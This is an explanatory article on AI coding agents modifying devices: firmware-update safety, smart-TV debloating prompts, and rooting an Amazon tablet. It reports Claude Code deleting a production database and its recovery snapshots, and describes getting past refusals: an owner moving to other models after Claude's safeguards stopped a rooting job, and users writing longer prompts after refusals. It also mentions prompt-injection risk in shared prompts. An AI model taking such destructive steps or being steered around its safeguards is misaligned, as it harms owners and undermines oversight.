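# How language-model agents reprogram hardware, and how their work is checked

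## Why some device reprogramming is hard to script

An agent is a language model that runs commands through tools, reads the results and chooses its next step. Programmers first used agents on ordinary software. In 2026, owners and researchers also used them on physical devices such as televisions, e-readers, laptops and bare circuit boards. Most of that work involves either a device's firmware, the stored software that runs its hardware, or new software that has to communicate with the device.

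Engineers have long automated device reprogramming when the same job repeats. A factory programs the same chip thousands of times with the same commands, and a short script does this better than a person would. A script helps much less when someone owns a single ageing appliance with no manual, even if the final change is only a few lines long. The difficulty of scripting depends mostly on the device and its surroundings, and the conditions that make it hard also make mistakes more serious.

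### One firmware update from start to finish

*IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, describes the usual sequence for updating small connected devices. A developer compiles the program into a firmware image, a file that may contain the device's complete software. The developer also writes and signs a manifest, a short description of the image, and uploads both to a server. The device detects that an update exists, fetches and validates the manifest, and then downloads the image. Before installing anything, it must check whether the author is trusted, whether the image arrived intact and is meant for this kind of device, and whether it is older than the firmware already running.

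The next step is flashing, which means writing new firmware into a device's permanent memory. Espressif's chips, which go into many cheap smart-home products, have a fairly safe way of doing this. Espressif's *Over The Air Updates (OTA)* describes a scheme in which the memory has at least two slots for the main program. The old program keeps running from one slot while the chip writes the update to the other. Once the update passes verification, the chip changes a small record of which slot to start from, and the device restarts.

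The bootloader, the small program that starts a device and loads its main software, then reads the record of which slot to use and selects the new image. If the developer has turned on Espressif's rollback option, which is off by default, the new program gets one start in which to test itself and confirm that it works. If the program reports a failure or crashes, or the device loses power before the program confirms, the next restart brings back the old program. The device keeps the slot record in two separate sectors of memory, so if power fails during a write to one, the other remains readable.

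Verification only establishes that the right file arrived, so an image that passes it still needs the self-test. ESP Component Registry's *OTA API Rollback Example* gives examples of faults that can occur even when a program builds, downloads and starts cleanly. The new program may have the wrong Wi-Fi password, lose contact with an attached component, or run for ten seconds and then crash.

Some parts of the memory have no spare slot. Espressif calls updates to the bootloader, the partition table (the map of what sits where in memory) and stored data "unsafe" because the chip downloads the new version to a temporary area and then copies it over the old one. A power cut during copying can leave the device unable to start. For a similar reason, Moran's architecture assumes that the bootloader, or at least a minimal part of it, stays unchanged.

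A device is bricked when it no longer starts or responds after a failed change. Some recover through a fallback built into the chip, while others need a technician or a new circuit board. Manufacturers have bricked their own products. Morales (2026), in *Samsung's disastrous firmware update bricks refrigerators ahead of South Korean holiday*, reported that owners complained of spoiled food just before the three-day holiday, and that repair visits were delayed into October.

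### Twenty-seven boards that a script can handle

TinyUSB is an open-source project that writes USB software for microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers inside most electronic devices. Its maintainers test proposed code changes on real boards before accepting them. TinyUSB's *Hardware in the Loop (HIL)* describes a rig that holds 27 boards and recovers them without human help. "Hardware in the loop" means that code runs on the real device and measurements go back to whoever wrote the code.

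The flashing script that TinyUSB publishes is simple, with one short routine for each flashing tool. For boards on a J-Link, a common debug probe (an adapter that controls a chip directly), the routine halts the processor, resets it, loads the file, resets again and starts the program. By default, the script kills any command that runs longer than 180 seconds and records a failure. It also specifies which type of file each tool needs. The test run skips any board that has no fresh build, because it would otherwise flash a stale file from another folder without anyone noticing.

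Much of the script's value lies in exceptions that the maintainers found by measurement. The script flashes some boards through OpenOCD, an open-source debugging tool, and normally reads the memory back afterward to compare it with the file. This comparison always failed on boards with chips from the manufacturer WCH, because the connection returned one repeated word instead of the memory's contents. The maintainers measured the fault on two boards on 30 July 2026 and exempted only WCH chips. In a code comment, they warn against dropping the comparison everywhere, since a partial or corrupt write would then count as a success and the tests would run on bad firmware. The rig's separate health check likewise counts a board as "ok" after a full run only if it has been "flashed and verified", and counts a write that silently did nothing as a failure.

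The script can also reset one kind of hung chip. When a Raspberry Pi RP2040 or RP2350 stops responding to its debug probe, OpenOCD prints one of two known error messages. The script looks for that exact wording, resets the chip through a special debug port that still works, and leaves the caller to retry the flash. Otherwise somebody would have to unplug the board by hand, because the rig's hubs keep powering a board even after software switches its port off.

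The script can do all of this without judgement because the maintainers made the decisions beforehand. A configuration file lists every board by its chip's unique ID and every probe by its serial number, so a change in USB address cannot cause the script to send firmware to the wrong board. Each board has its own probe, and the probes are on separate hubs from the boards, so a malfunctioning board cannot disconnect the probe needed to reset it.

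### Four light bulbs that it could not

DeCarlo's *Teaching an AI Agent to Talk to a Light Bulb* describes a job that looks smaller. Sengled, a maker of smart bulbs, had let its cloud service go offline, and volunteers had built a local replacement server. Pairing a bulb with that server often stalled, and even after a successful pairing, the bulb could lose its Wi-Fi credentials at the next power cycle. DeCarlo worked on the problem with Claude, Anthropic's model, running as an agent in a code editor. The cause was three mismatches in the encrypted connection between bulb and server. The fix took about 120 lines in one file on the server and did not change the bulb's firmware. DeCarlo says finding it took about a week of evenings.

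Every attempt began with resetting the bulb by switching it off and on five times at two-second intervals. DeCarlo's computer then had to join a temporary Wi-Fi network created by the bulb, send the home network's credentials, and rejoin the home network to check whether the bulb appeared there. The computer initially had only one network connection, so joining the bulb's network cut DeCarlo off from the agent, which ran in the cloud. An Ethernet cable fixed this. DeCarlo estimates that walking around with a screwdriver and a bulb took about 80% of the elapsed time.

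Physical steps like these are the most obvious obstacle to scripting. A relay on the lamp's power supply could have done the switching, but few people would install one for four bulbs. TinyUSB's probes and hubs are worth setting up because the same boards go through the same tests week after week.

Hidden state is a subtler problem, because a device's past or present condition can decide whether a command works without showing up in the command's output. The Sengled bulbs could flash rapidly for a minute and then stay lit, or flash slowly without stopping, and only one of these patterns meant that the bulb had paired. The agent had no camera, and DeCarlo kept forgetting to type in what the light was doing.

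Philips had a larger-scale problem with hidden state in the Hue Bridge Pro, a hub that controls smart lights. Rao (2026) reported in *There's finally a fix for this device-killing smart home glitch* that an update from early June had bricked some hubs, fewer than 100 worldwide by the company's count, while other owners ran the same version without trouble. According to Philips's changelog for the fix, the fault occurred on hubs whose owners had disabled automatic updates "for an extended period" and then started a waiting update by hand. A test on a new hub would therefore very probably have missed the fault.

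Units also vary. DeCarlo's bulbs looked identical and were easy to mix up, even with labels showing the last four characters of their network addresses. Some were already dead when the work began, but DeCarlo did not know that. TinyUSB's list of unique IDs deals with mix-ups on a rig, but only if someone can first read an ID from each device.

The bulbs also had little documentation. The most useful evidence about their software was a list of text fragments that an earlier contributor had extracted from the firmware of another Sengled model. The agent used the list to recognise Amazon's software kit for connected devices and work out which error messages to search for. TinyUSB's maintainers, by contrast, could consult the RP2040's datasheet, and a comment in their script cites the section that explains the special debug port.

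DeCarlo had several bulbs, but most households own one refrigerator and one television, so the first attempt is made on the device the household uses. Programmers normally make a script reliable by running it, watching it fail and correcting it, but they can't do this when a failure can brick the only unit.

An agent helps with some of these conditions because it can choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, whereas a script's author has to decide everything in advance. Claude compared logs from DeCarlo's attempts, noticed that the bulb had never sent a particular message, and proposed new connection settings. It could do little about the physical steps, and it knew the state of the bulbs only from DeCarlo and the logs.

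### What cheaper attempts leave out

On 20 July, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and co-creator of the web framework Django, attributed the stories then circulating about agents and household devices to a change in the effort required. Willison argued that reverse-engineering a device at home was always possible but seldom worth the effort. An experienced programmer also knew that an undocumented interface might change later, so even a success meant committing to tedious maintenance. Agents reduce the initial effort and how much is lost when an attempt fails. They also make maintenance less discouraging, because the owner can throw the code away and have an agent rewrite it.

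Willison's argument rests on anecdotes, not measurements, but it fits the bulbs well. It is most convincing for software that only sends messages to a device, where a failed attempt wastes some time but leaves the device unchanged. DeCarlo deliberately created those conditions by using a setting that ran the server without its firmware-flashing parts, and could then experiment for hours with no risk of bricking a bulb.

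The argument leaves out the damage a wrong write can do. In March 2025 a Samsung update disabled some of the company's soundbars, and according to T3's *Samsung admits it may have bricked your soundbar, offers free repairs*, they had to be repaired in person because no further update could fix them. Endicott (2026), in *If you own a Lenovo Legion Go, hold off*, reported black screens on Lenovo's handheld gaming computers after an update to the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC, and noted that repairs outside the warranty are not cheap. Philips replaced the hubs that its update had bricked, as Chen (2026) reported in *Philips offers free replacements after update bricked smart lighting hubs*. Owners whose own agents write the wrong firmware can't ask for a free repair on the grounds that the manufacturer made the mistake.

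Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose an owner would pay $100 to have a refrigerator report its temperature to a phone. The project isn't worthwhile if it takes $300 of the owner's time, but it is if an agent can do it for $15. Now suppose the job includes a firmware write with a 5% chance of ruining a $2,000 refrigerator. That step adds an expected loss of $100, so the owner would lose $15 on average even with the agent. Cheaper code doesn't reduce the loss from a ruined refrigerator, and it may increase the total damage because people will attempt more jobs.

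### Checks before and after a write

An irreversible step is one that cannot be undone with the tools at hand. A hung RP2040 only briefly interrupts TinyUSB's rig, but the board is unusable for an owner who has no debug probe and does not think to unplug it. A few steps are irreversible for everyone. Espressif's chips contain eFuses, which are bits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. They can be used to record a minimum security version, after which the chip permanently rejects older firmware.

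A step can also become irreversible because an earlier one destroyed the means of undoing it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* recounts how Anthropic's coding agent wiped two and a half years of a website's records while Alexey Grigorev was using it. A deleted database can normally be restored, but the agent had also deleted the recovery snapshots. The incident ended fairly well. The equivalent on a device would be erasing the only copy of the original firmware.

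The usual protection is a verification gate, a check that must pass before the next step can run. The Espressif update has two. The image must pass verification before the chip changes its starting slot, and the new program must pass a self-test before it becomes permanent.

A simple calculation illustrates why gates are useful. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. The probability that all 20 steps succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the agent would fail about one such job in three.

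Now add a check after every step that catches 90% of errors and allows one retry. A step then succeeds either at the first attempt, or after an error that the check catches and the retry corrects:

0.98 + (0.02 × 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.9976

Over 20 steps, this gives a success rate of 0.9976²⁰, or about 95%, even though the agent is no more skilful than before.

The retry works only if the device is still in a condition to accept it. When an irreversible step goes wrong, the check afterwards can report the damage and do nothing else, so the chance of success at that step stays at 98%. The more steps of this kind a job contains, the less the checks achieve:

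| Irreversible steps among the 20 | Chance that the whole job succeeds, with checks only after each step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 20 | 67% |

One irreversible step is easy to overlook because it hardly changes the total. But if it fails, the owner may lose the device, rather than just the afternoon lost to a failed reversible step.

An irreversible step therefore has to be checked before it runs. If the likely error is a wrong file or a wrong target, and a check before the write catches 90% of such errors, the chance of harm falls from one in 50 to about one in 500. The checks in Moran's architecture for origin, corruption, device type and age are all of this kind, because a device can run them before it changes anything.

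Checking in advance whether the new firmware works is harder, because the surest test is to run it. Espressif's spare slot avoids this problem by making the write reversible. Practicing on an identical unit serves much the same purpose, if the owner has one and the two units do not differ in hidden state.

Real errors are less independent than the illustration assumes. An agent that has mistaken one model of bulb for another will probably repeat the mistake at every later step, and a retry based on the same belief will fail in the same way. A check helps most when it uses evidence that the agent did not produce, such as memory read back from the chip or a person looking at the light. Checks can also reject good writes, and somebody will eventually disable a check that always fails. TinyUSB's read-back comparison rejected every write to the WCH boards, good or bad.

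In an early public demonstration of an agent working on hardware, a person had to approve the agent's command before it ran. In March 2025 Adafruit Industries, an American company that sells electronics to hobbyists, published a video in which its founder, Limor Fried, used Claude Code with a small Arduino-compatible board and a colour sensor. According to Slashdot's *Adafruit Successfully Automates Arduino Development Using 'Claude Code' LLM*, the job began with converting the sensor's datasheet from PDF to text. The agent displayed the command it was about to run, with the prompt "Do you want to proceed?" It then used the datasheet to produce a map of the sensor's registers (the numbered memory locations through which a program controls the sensor) and the C++ header files for a driver.

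Hettinga's *Claude Code to automate your Arduino/hardware development* quotes Adafruit's description of the result as a "semi-automated workflow". The agent could compile the code, upload it to the board, test it and suggest fixes for errors. Adafruit found it very useful for tedious debugging but less than perfect for higher-level driver design. Fried compared the arrangement to driving a car with a copilot giving directions.

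When an agent asks before running each command, a person can catch errors before an irreversible step. How many they catch depends on what they know. Fried is an engineer, had the manufacturer's datasheet and was working with a board made for repeated reprogramming. The owner of an undocumented appliance may have nothing to compare the command with.

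## Smart TVs cleaned up by coding agents

Many televisions run Android TV or Google TV, versions of Google's Android system for large screens. The manufacturer can preinstall apps, sell banners on the home screen and collect data about what the owner watches. In autumn 2026 thousands of owners had coding agents get rid of these apps, banners and tracking. Most had no manual for the TV's software, but Android has a built-in way to switch off an app without deleting it, which many appliances lack.

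People cleaned up smart TVs by hand before agents did. freya.cat's *How to unenshittificate your Google TV* (2025) gives instructions for owners willing to type the commands themselves, and warns that doing the steps in the wrong order will probably brick the set. On 27 August 2026, Mert Cobanov, an AI engineer, posted that Claude had connected to a television, switched off apps, installed a plain home screen and shortened the animations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Developer uses Claude Code to debloat Android smart TV*, the agent did this without root access (full administrative control of the operating system). Seven weeks later, another owner's post drew millions of views and many imitators.

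### Two televisions and their figures

That owner was Gathin, a developer in India whose parents' Xiaomi television showed a sponsored advertisement before they could open Netflix. Gathin gave Claude Code the model number. The agent found the set on the home Wi-Fi, dealt with 25 Xiaomi packages (Android's units of installed software, usually apps or background services) and wrote a new launcher, the app that draws the home screen. The job took 90 minutes, according to *Claude Code Stripped the Ads Off a Xiaomi TV in 90 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026).

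In a post on 17 October, Gathin described the 25 packages as "removed". Rijo (2026), in *CleanYourTV gains 30,900 GitHub stars by removing Google TV home screen ads*, noticed that the project's documentation uses different wording, because the method disables packages rather than uninstalling them. The difference matters to an owner who later wants a package back.

Mihir Gupta, another developer, had a TCL television that had become unbearably slow. In about half a day, Claude Code disabled 25 preinstalled apps and replaced the home screen with an Apple TV-style one. The headline of 송 (2026), *클로드 코드로 TCL 구글TV 앱 25개를 껐더니 메모리 192MB가 83MB로 줄었다*, attributes a fall in memory use from 192 MB to 83 MB to switching off the apps. But according to Gupta's documentation, as the article quotes it, those figures cover only the home screen's memory use, on a set with 2 GB in total.

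The saving, about 5% of the set's memory, probably came mostly from the new launcher and not from the 25 apps, because Gupta had replaced the home screen. A second article, *스마트TV 광고 떼는 클로드 코드 열풍…조회 620만 속 벽돌 된 TV도 나왔다* (송, 2026), adds that Gupta's post on X describes the same numbers as the sizes of the old and new launchers, which does not match the documentation. The television may well respond faster, but neither version measures speed. Timing how long an app takes to open, before and after, would have tested that directly.

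Gathin published the prompt, the launcher's source code and a list of pitfalls, and this collection grew into a project called CleanYourTV. On 20 October, Mehta (2026), in *Fed up with ads and bloatware on your smart TV?*, gave the developer's count as more than 80 models. Four days later, Rijo found 260 models from 77 brands in the repository. Faisal's article, dated 23 November, lists tested set-ups for 107 models from 37 brands, but that figure was already about a month old. By early December, the project's site, Gathin's *CleanYourTV*, listed 529 models from 145 brands and more than 150,000 downloads in the first two weeks.

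A smaller project, dumbtv, changes more on each set. Its developer, Muzzammil Yasin Sabuwala, wrote it with help from three language models and reported in October that more than 100 people had used it. On Amazon's Fire TV, which is based on Android, dumbtv switches off about 65 packages, including some that identify what is on the screen for Amazon's advertising. dumbtv also runs a filter on the television that blocks connections to Amazon's data-collection and update servers, as 송 describes.

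### From finding the set to restarting it

The agent runs on the owner's computer and sends commands to the television over the home network through the Android Debug Bridge, a standard developer tool for controlling Android devices. The owner first has to turn on debugging in the television's developer menu and approve the computer in a dialog on the television screen.

To use the prompt in Cobanov's *Clean up your Android TV*, the owner fills in the television's model and network address and pastes the text into Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent connects to the television, measures memory use, and saves a list of which packages are installed and which are already switched off.

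Next it sorts the packages into three groups. The first is obvious junk, such as demos, unused streaming apps and software that reports viewing data. The second is apps the owner might use, which the agent has to ask about. The third is packages the agent must leave alone. Ansub Khan, a YouTuber with a similar project called TV Detox, describes nearly the same sorting, as 송 reports.

A fixed script would struggle with this step on an unfamiliar set, because someone has to judge what each package does, often from little more than its name, which can be misleading. Cobanov's television had a package named com.tcl.suspension that looked like junk but was actually the menu for choosing a source. Disabling it stopped the "Inputs" button on the remote from working, and Cobanov could no longer switch to HDMI.

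Once the owner approves the first group, the agent may disable at most ten packages before it must stop and let the owner test the Inputs button, HDMI, Netflix, YouTube, the sound and the on-screen keyboard. If everything works, the agent moves on to the next batch. If something has broken, the agent re-enables the whole batch and narrows the fault down one package at a time. This pause is a verification gate that uses evidence the agent does not produce. The owner can hear that the sound has gone, but the agent may not be able to tell this from a command that returned no error.

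The original home screen has to stay until its replacement works. In Cobanov's version, the owner installs the new launcher, opens it and makes it the default, and only then does the agent disable the old one. Accounts differ on what happens if the old launcher is disabled first. freya.cat predicts a bricked set, and Cobanov predicts a black screen. Gathin's early repository, tv-vibehack, warned that the home button would open a factory test app. Each account could be right for different televisions. A television with a black screen may also still accept commands from the computer, so it is not necessarily bricked.

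At the end, the agent restarts the television, confirms that the new home screen is still there, and repeats the memory measurements. 송, following It's FOSS, a site about open-source software, advises the owner to then turn debugging off, because leaving it on keeps a control port open to the home network.

### Why a disabled app can come back

Android keeps an app's files separately from its record of which apps may run. Disabling an app changes the record but not the files, so an agent that disables the wrong app has normally deleted nothing and can restore the app with the opposite command. Android also usually keeps the original files of preinstalled apps in a part of storage that the debugging tool cannot change without root access.

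CleanYourTV and dumbtv both rely on this. Before CleanYourTV changes anything, it saves a list of the packages and settings, which a restore script later uses to put them back. Sabuwala also supplies a single script that undoes every step.

Uninstalling packages is riskier than disabling them, and Cobanov's prompt forbids it. Removing a system package can disable the home button or the switch between HDMI inputs. The owner then needs a way to reinstall the package, whereas re-enabling a disabled one takes one short command.

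But the undo command works only if the television can receive it. Cobanov's list of packages that must stay on includes a location service, and disabling it sends the set into a boot loop, in which it keeps restarting without finishing startup. All of its files are still there, but the television may never run long enough to accept the command that would repair it. A factory reset normally clears the record of disabled apps, if the owner can still start one. If not, the owner can't undo the change, even though disabling an app is normally reversible.

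The tests between batches would not catch this fault in time. A package needed only at start-up can be missing without any effect until the set restarts, and Cobanov's prompt calls for a restart only after the agent has worked through the packages. Restarting after every batch would narrow the cause to ten packages, but the set would still be stuck. The list of packages to leave alone protects the set better because the agent checks it before running the command.

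Root access lets an agent alter or delete the system's own files, which removes the limit on what it can damage. Re-enabling an app does nothing if its files are gone. The owner would need a copy of the originals and a way to write them to a television that may no longer start. Cobanov warns that unlocking the bootloader to get root access triggers a factory reset and can downgrade the set's copy-protection certificate, after which Netflix plays only in standard definition. Cobanov sees no benefit in rooting the set, since disabling apps works without it.

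In October 2026, a rooted LG television belonging to a writer for the news site Decrypt stopped working. LG's sets run webOS, not Android, and Gathin states that CleanYourTV cannot run on them, so the project's one-command undo would not have been available. The failure alone does not establish that root access was to blame. That depends on which change was made last before the set failed, whether anyone had checked that change against the exact model and software version, and whether a copy of the original files existed. Gathin's site has a guide for owners of LG, Samsung and Roku sets that explains how to turn off most of the tracking without root access.

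Since the original apps remain on the set, a manufacturer can also switch them on again. Rijo notes that a software update can bring the advertisements back. dumbtv guards against this on Fire TV by blocking the update servers, which presumably blocks security fixes too.

### What a shared prompt adds

Some owners did not use a shared prompt. Ryan Doyle sent Claude Code the product page of a television and asked whether it could hack the set. The agent guided him through the process, and he posted a video of the television running faster. 송 reports that Claude refused other people who asked it to hack their televisions, and that they had to write a longer prompt. Reusing a prompt that has worked for others makes the result somewhat more predictable.

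Cobanov's prompt also passes on what earlier users learned from their mistakes. A new agent looking at a TCL set could easily repeat his error with the Inputs menu, but one that has read the prompt has a description of what the package involved does before it sees the name. TinyUSB's maintainers built up the exceptions in their flashing script in much the same way.

The longer the list of packages, the more likely an agent is to misjudge at least one. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent working from names alone has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each package. It would make at least one mistake in 22% of jobs with 25 packages and in 48% of jobs with 65, about the number that dumbtv disables on Fire TV. Most of these mistakes would only remove a button and take a few minutes to fix, but using a list that other people have tried on the same model should prevent many of them.

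Cobanov's list helps less on other TV models, because most of its brand-specific entries are TCL packages. For other brands, the prompt requires the agent to find the equivalents itself, which means judging unfamiliar package names. The agent must ask the owner when it is unsure, but few owners will know the answer. CleanYourTV handles this problem better because it has a separate list for each TV model.

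Those lists are stronger evidence if each model was tested on several sets. CleanYourTV has 529 tested models and just over 440 contributors, some of whom may have worked only on the code or documentation, so many entries probably rest on one person's television. Two sets of the same model can run different software versions or, like the Hue hubs, differ in hidden state. Fire TV devices vary similarly. Mehta reports that Amazon blocks changes to the home screen on some of its devices, while dumbtv replaced it on a device running one version of Fire OS.

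Khan tested TV Detox only on emulators, programs that imitate a television on a computer, which is a weaker check than testing on real sets. An emulator can show whether the commands run and the new home screen appears, but it is unlikely to reproduce a manufacturer's own Inputs menu, where Cobanov's trouble began.

An agent can make mistakes even with a well-tested prompt, because it interprets the prompt anew each time. Cobanov's rule against uninstalling is a plain-language instruction, so the debugging tool will still run an uninstall command if the agent sends one. The harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, limits and checks, could enforce the rule more strictly by rejecting any such command.

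Sharing prompts also creates a security problem, because an owner who points an agent at a public repository lets strangers' text direct a program that can run commands on a home computer. Mehta worries that projects written this quickly neglect security and are open to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions where an agent will read them. Mehta also doubts that the developers will maintain them for long. Having many contributors improves the lists, but it also means more submissions that could contain an unnoticed harmful line. The owner can read the prompt before using it, and Cobanov's is short enough to make this realistic.

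### Bricked sets and the missing count

The warnings began before CleanYourTV existed. On 27 September, three weeks before Gathin's post, Paul (2026) wrote in *Why letting Claude clean your TV's bloatware isn't the best idea* that readers of the technology site Engadget should not risk letting an AI bot crash their television. In November, Nield (2026) gave Popular Science readers similar advice about everyday devices in *'Vibe coding' is risky*, because the experiments could brick expensive ones.

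Gathin replies that the apps are only disabled, and that one command returns the television exactly to its earlier state. This is a good answer for the most common kind of mistake, which is disabling the wrong package on a set that still starts. An owner could check the claim by restoring the set and comparing its packages and settings with the saved list. The command does not help if the television can no longer receive it.

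Press accounts give little detail about failures. Mehta mentions one user on X who bricked a television and another who got stuck halfway through a job on a Fire TV device. 송 describes what appear to be the same two cases, so both reports may refer to a single bricked Android set. Mehta does not explain which command caused the damage, whether the owner had followed a shared prompt, or whether anyone later revived the set. Without those facts, the case can't be counted for or against CleanYourTV.

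One reported bricked set among 150,000 downloads does not show that the risk is negligible, because neither number is suitable for calculating a failure rate. Some people download a project and never run it, while others copy the prompt from a friend and are not counted. Someone whose television has died may blame the television or not post about it. CleanYourTV's site displays 241 televisions sent in by their owners, but such a gallery tends to attract people who are pleased with the result.

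Press stories about bricked televisions are poor evidence of how risky the cleanup is, as two invented cases show. In the first, 100,000 owners attempt it, 1,000 brick their sets, and the press reports one in 500 of those losses. In the second, the same number attempt it, four brick their sets, and the press reports half of those losses. Both cases produce two reports, although the risk to an owner is 250 times higher in the first.

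The list of tested models has a similar gap. Its 529 entries show that the job can succeed on those models, which is useful to their owners, but not how often it fails. Owners have little reason to submit a list that did not work, and someone may have needed several tries to produce one that did. If every entry were a first attempt, recorded whatever the outcome, and none had bricked a set, the failure rate would probably be below about 0.6%.

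To measure the failure rate, a project would have to register attempts before the agent changed anything and then find out how each one ended, including those whose owners stopped replying. If the true rate were 1%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no bricked sets in 300 attempts, so that result would be fair evidence of a lower rate. The project would also need to count a lost Inputs button separately from a bricked set, since an owner can usually restore the button with one command.

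## A locked tablet worked on by four models

Owners could clean up their televisions without root access because Android let them switch packages off and on again. Eric Pardee's Amazon tablet allowed this for some packages but blocked it for others, including some with permission to restart the tablet. Pardee, who has twenty years of experience in technology and a background in information security, used four models to diagnose the problem and get past the block. One of them stopped helping partway through, and a mismatched file misled the agents that continued.

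### Five months of diagnosis

In *Amazon kept shutting down my tablet*, Pardee describes buying a 2021-model Fire HD 10 on eBay for $114.26 in November 2022 and keeping it plugged in all day as a smart-home control panel. Last winter it began shutting down completely, sometimes twice a day. The tablet's log recorded a "Software_Shutdown", meaning that a program with the necessary permission had turned it off.

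Pardee spent months on the problem with Claude Code. At one point they blamed the charging, a diagnosis Pardee now calls "deeply wrong". The suspicion was natural because the tablet never left its charger. The log entry alone could not have ruled it out, since Android also shuts down through software when the battery runs out or the device overheats. A record of the battery's charge and temperature just before each shutdown would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

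They then disabled five Amazon services that had permission to restart the tablet or shut it down. The fault stopped for a few months, which is fairly good evidence that the services were involved. It also shows that an intermittent fault can return after months, although most owners would have considered the tablet repaired after two weeks without it.

Three more Amazon packages had permission to restart the tablet, and Android rejected the command to disable them because they were protected. The error message identified one, which appears from its name to be the software updater. An updater needs this permission because installing a new system normally requires a restart. Removing the updater would also stop security fixes.

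Pardee needed root access to remove the protected packages, and nobody had published a way to get it on this model. Members of XDA, a forum for people who modify Android devices, had discussed the problem since October 2022. Amazon had blocked one possible method, which used the start-up code built into the chip. Claude's safeguards then stopped it from continuing the work.

### What root access cost

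On the evening of 13 August 2026, Pardee connected the tablet to a computer and gave the problem to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in July. Kimi K3 first said, as Claude had months earlier, that there was no known method and that Amazon had closed every documented one. Pardee replied that the model was relying on other people's old work and might find something they had missed. Kimi K3 then found a way in through an old security flaw that was still unpatched on the tablet.

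The first answer was probably accurate about what people had published. But it didn't establish whether this tablet had a usable flaw, which the agent could learn only by studying the tablet's software.

Pardee then brought in two models from another Chinese company, Z.ai. The costs were as follows:

| Model | Part in the work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Five months of diagnosis | Covered by a subscription Pardee already had |
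| Kimi K3 | Found the way to root access | $164.25 |
| GLM-5.2 | Found fatal bugs in the method | $21.90 |
| GLM-5.3 | Finished the job in one day | $80, for a new subscription |
| **Total additional cost** | | **$266.15** |

Secondary accounts disagree about GLM-5.2's contribution, but according to Pardee's own page, Kimi K3 found the method and GLM-5.2 "caught its fatal bugs". GLM-5.2 therefore acted as a reviewer, and a different model finished the work. The headline of Pastor (2026), in *Es mi dispositivo*, gives the number of models as three, while Pardee counts four. The article's summary also dates the purchase to 2021, which is the tablet's model year, not the year it was sold.

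The $266.15 Pardee spent would have bought two of the same tablet, with money left over. But a second Fire HD 10 would presumably have come with the same protected packages, so a tablet from another manufacturer is a fairer comparison. The total excludes Pardee's time and his existing Claude subscription, but includes the full price of a new subscription that he used to finish the job on its first day. Pardee would spend the money again because the project was fun and taught him a lot, but it was an expensive way to get a working control panel. Willison's argument about cheaper attempts applies more to Pardee's labour here than to the money he spent.

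Root access also doesn't prove that the shutdowns have stopped for good. Pastor's article appeared on 25 August, twelve days after Pardee first turned to Kimi K3, so the repaired tablet had been running for at most twelve days. The earlier fix had lasted for months before it failed.

### A system image from another build

Pardee's agents studied the tablet's software on a computer, using a system image, which is a file containing a copy of the operating system. They could search the image and take it apart more conveniently than they could on the tablet, and without risk to the device. But the image differed slightly from the build, or compiled version, installed on the tablet, so their correct reasoning about the image gave wrong results on the tablet.

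Software is sensitive to small differences of this kind. When a programmer changes a few lines and recompiles the program, much of what follows them may move to a new position. It is like adding a page to a book but keeping the old index. Entries for pages before the added one are still right, but entries for later pages are off by one.

A slight mismatch can be harder to notice than a large one. An image from a different tablet would probably fail the first comparison, but one from a neighbouring build may match almost everywhere the agent checks. When a step then fails on the device, the agent is likely to look for a mistake in its reasoning, and it may rewrite a sound analysis several times before anyone questions whether the image is the right one.

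The missing check was to confirm that the reference matched the device. Each Android build has a fingerprint, a line of text that identifies it, and an agent can compare the tablet's fingerprint with the one in the image in seconds. This should catch most mismatches. A stronger check is to compare hashes of the same file in both places. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and it will almost certainly differ if even one character does. But without root access, the agent may be unable to read the files that matter most, and must then rely on the fingerprint and the files it can read.

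An agent that notes a mismatch and continues anyway has gained very little, so the comparison should be a verification gate.

*The PurrTol*, by amemefarmer, describes an attempt with Claude to get root access on a Facebook Portal+, a 15.6-inch smart display that Meta stopped supporting in 2022. The owner wanted to turn it into a cat toy. On the first day, they queried the chip and learned that it was not the one named by teardown sites and forum posts. The tools they had prepared for the wrong chip were useless, but the check revealed the mistake before they did more work based on it.

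They were less careful with the date of the display's last security update. The Portal listed it as August 2019, so Claude assumed a certain flaw was still unpatched. Facebook had fixed the flaw without changing the date. Claude wrote 19 versions of a program that could not work, using about 300,000 tokens, the small units of text by which companies measure model use. Examining the installed software first would have taken about 8,000 tokens.

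These figures give a simple break-even point. The check costs 8,000 tokens every time and saves 300,000 when the reported date is misleading, so it pays for itself if that happens more than 2.7% of the time:

8,000 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 0.027

The numbers are Claude's estimates, and they aren't fully consistent. Another table on the same page lists the token use for this dead end as about 420,000, which would lower the break-even point to 1.9%. With either figure, the check is worthwhile even if the owner is fairly confident that the date is right.

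The chip's identity was read from the chip itself, but the update date came from a line of text that Facebook had written and had no need to keep accurate. An Android fingerprint is also a line of text, which is a reason to compare some of the actual files as well.

### What a second model can catch

Pardee created an informal review by passing the work from one model to another. GLM-5.2, which cost about 13% as much as Kimi K3, found bugs that would have made the method fail. A second model can find such bugs partly because it hasn't spent hours defending the ideas behind the program. The review is most useful before the program runs on the owner's only device, where a bug may cause damage as well as waste an attempt.

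A reviewer is much less useful if it has the same faulty evidence as the program's author. If a model receives the program and the wrong system image, it will check one against the other and find that they agree. Its approval then shows only that the program suits that image.

Invented figures show how this limits the value of extra reviewers. Suppose 30% of programs contain a fatal bug and a reviewer catches 80% of the bugs, leaving 6% of programs with one. Suppose also that one project in ten relies on the wrong image, and that this always ruins the result. If the reviewer uses the same image, the overall chance of failure is:

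0.10 + (0.90 × 0.06) ≈ 15%

A second reviewer as good as the first would catch 80% of the remaining bugs and reduce this to about 11%. Adding more reviewers could not bring it below 10% while they all used that image. Checking the image against the tablet addresses the larger part of the problem and doesn't require another model.

The notes that one model or session leaves for the next can cause the same problem. During the Portal project, Claude misread one line of the display's access rules and concluded that a promising route was closed. The conclusion went into the notes as an established fact, and the agent used about 200,000 tokens on alternatives it did not need. It estimated that a single search using about 2,000 tokens would have exposed the mistake.

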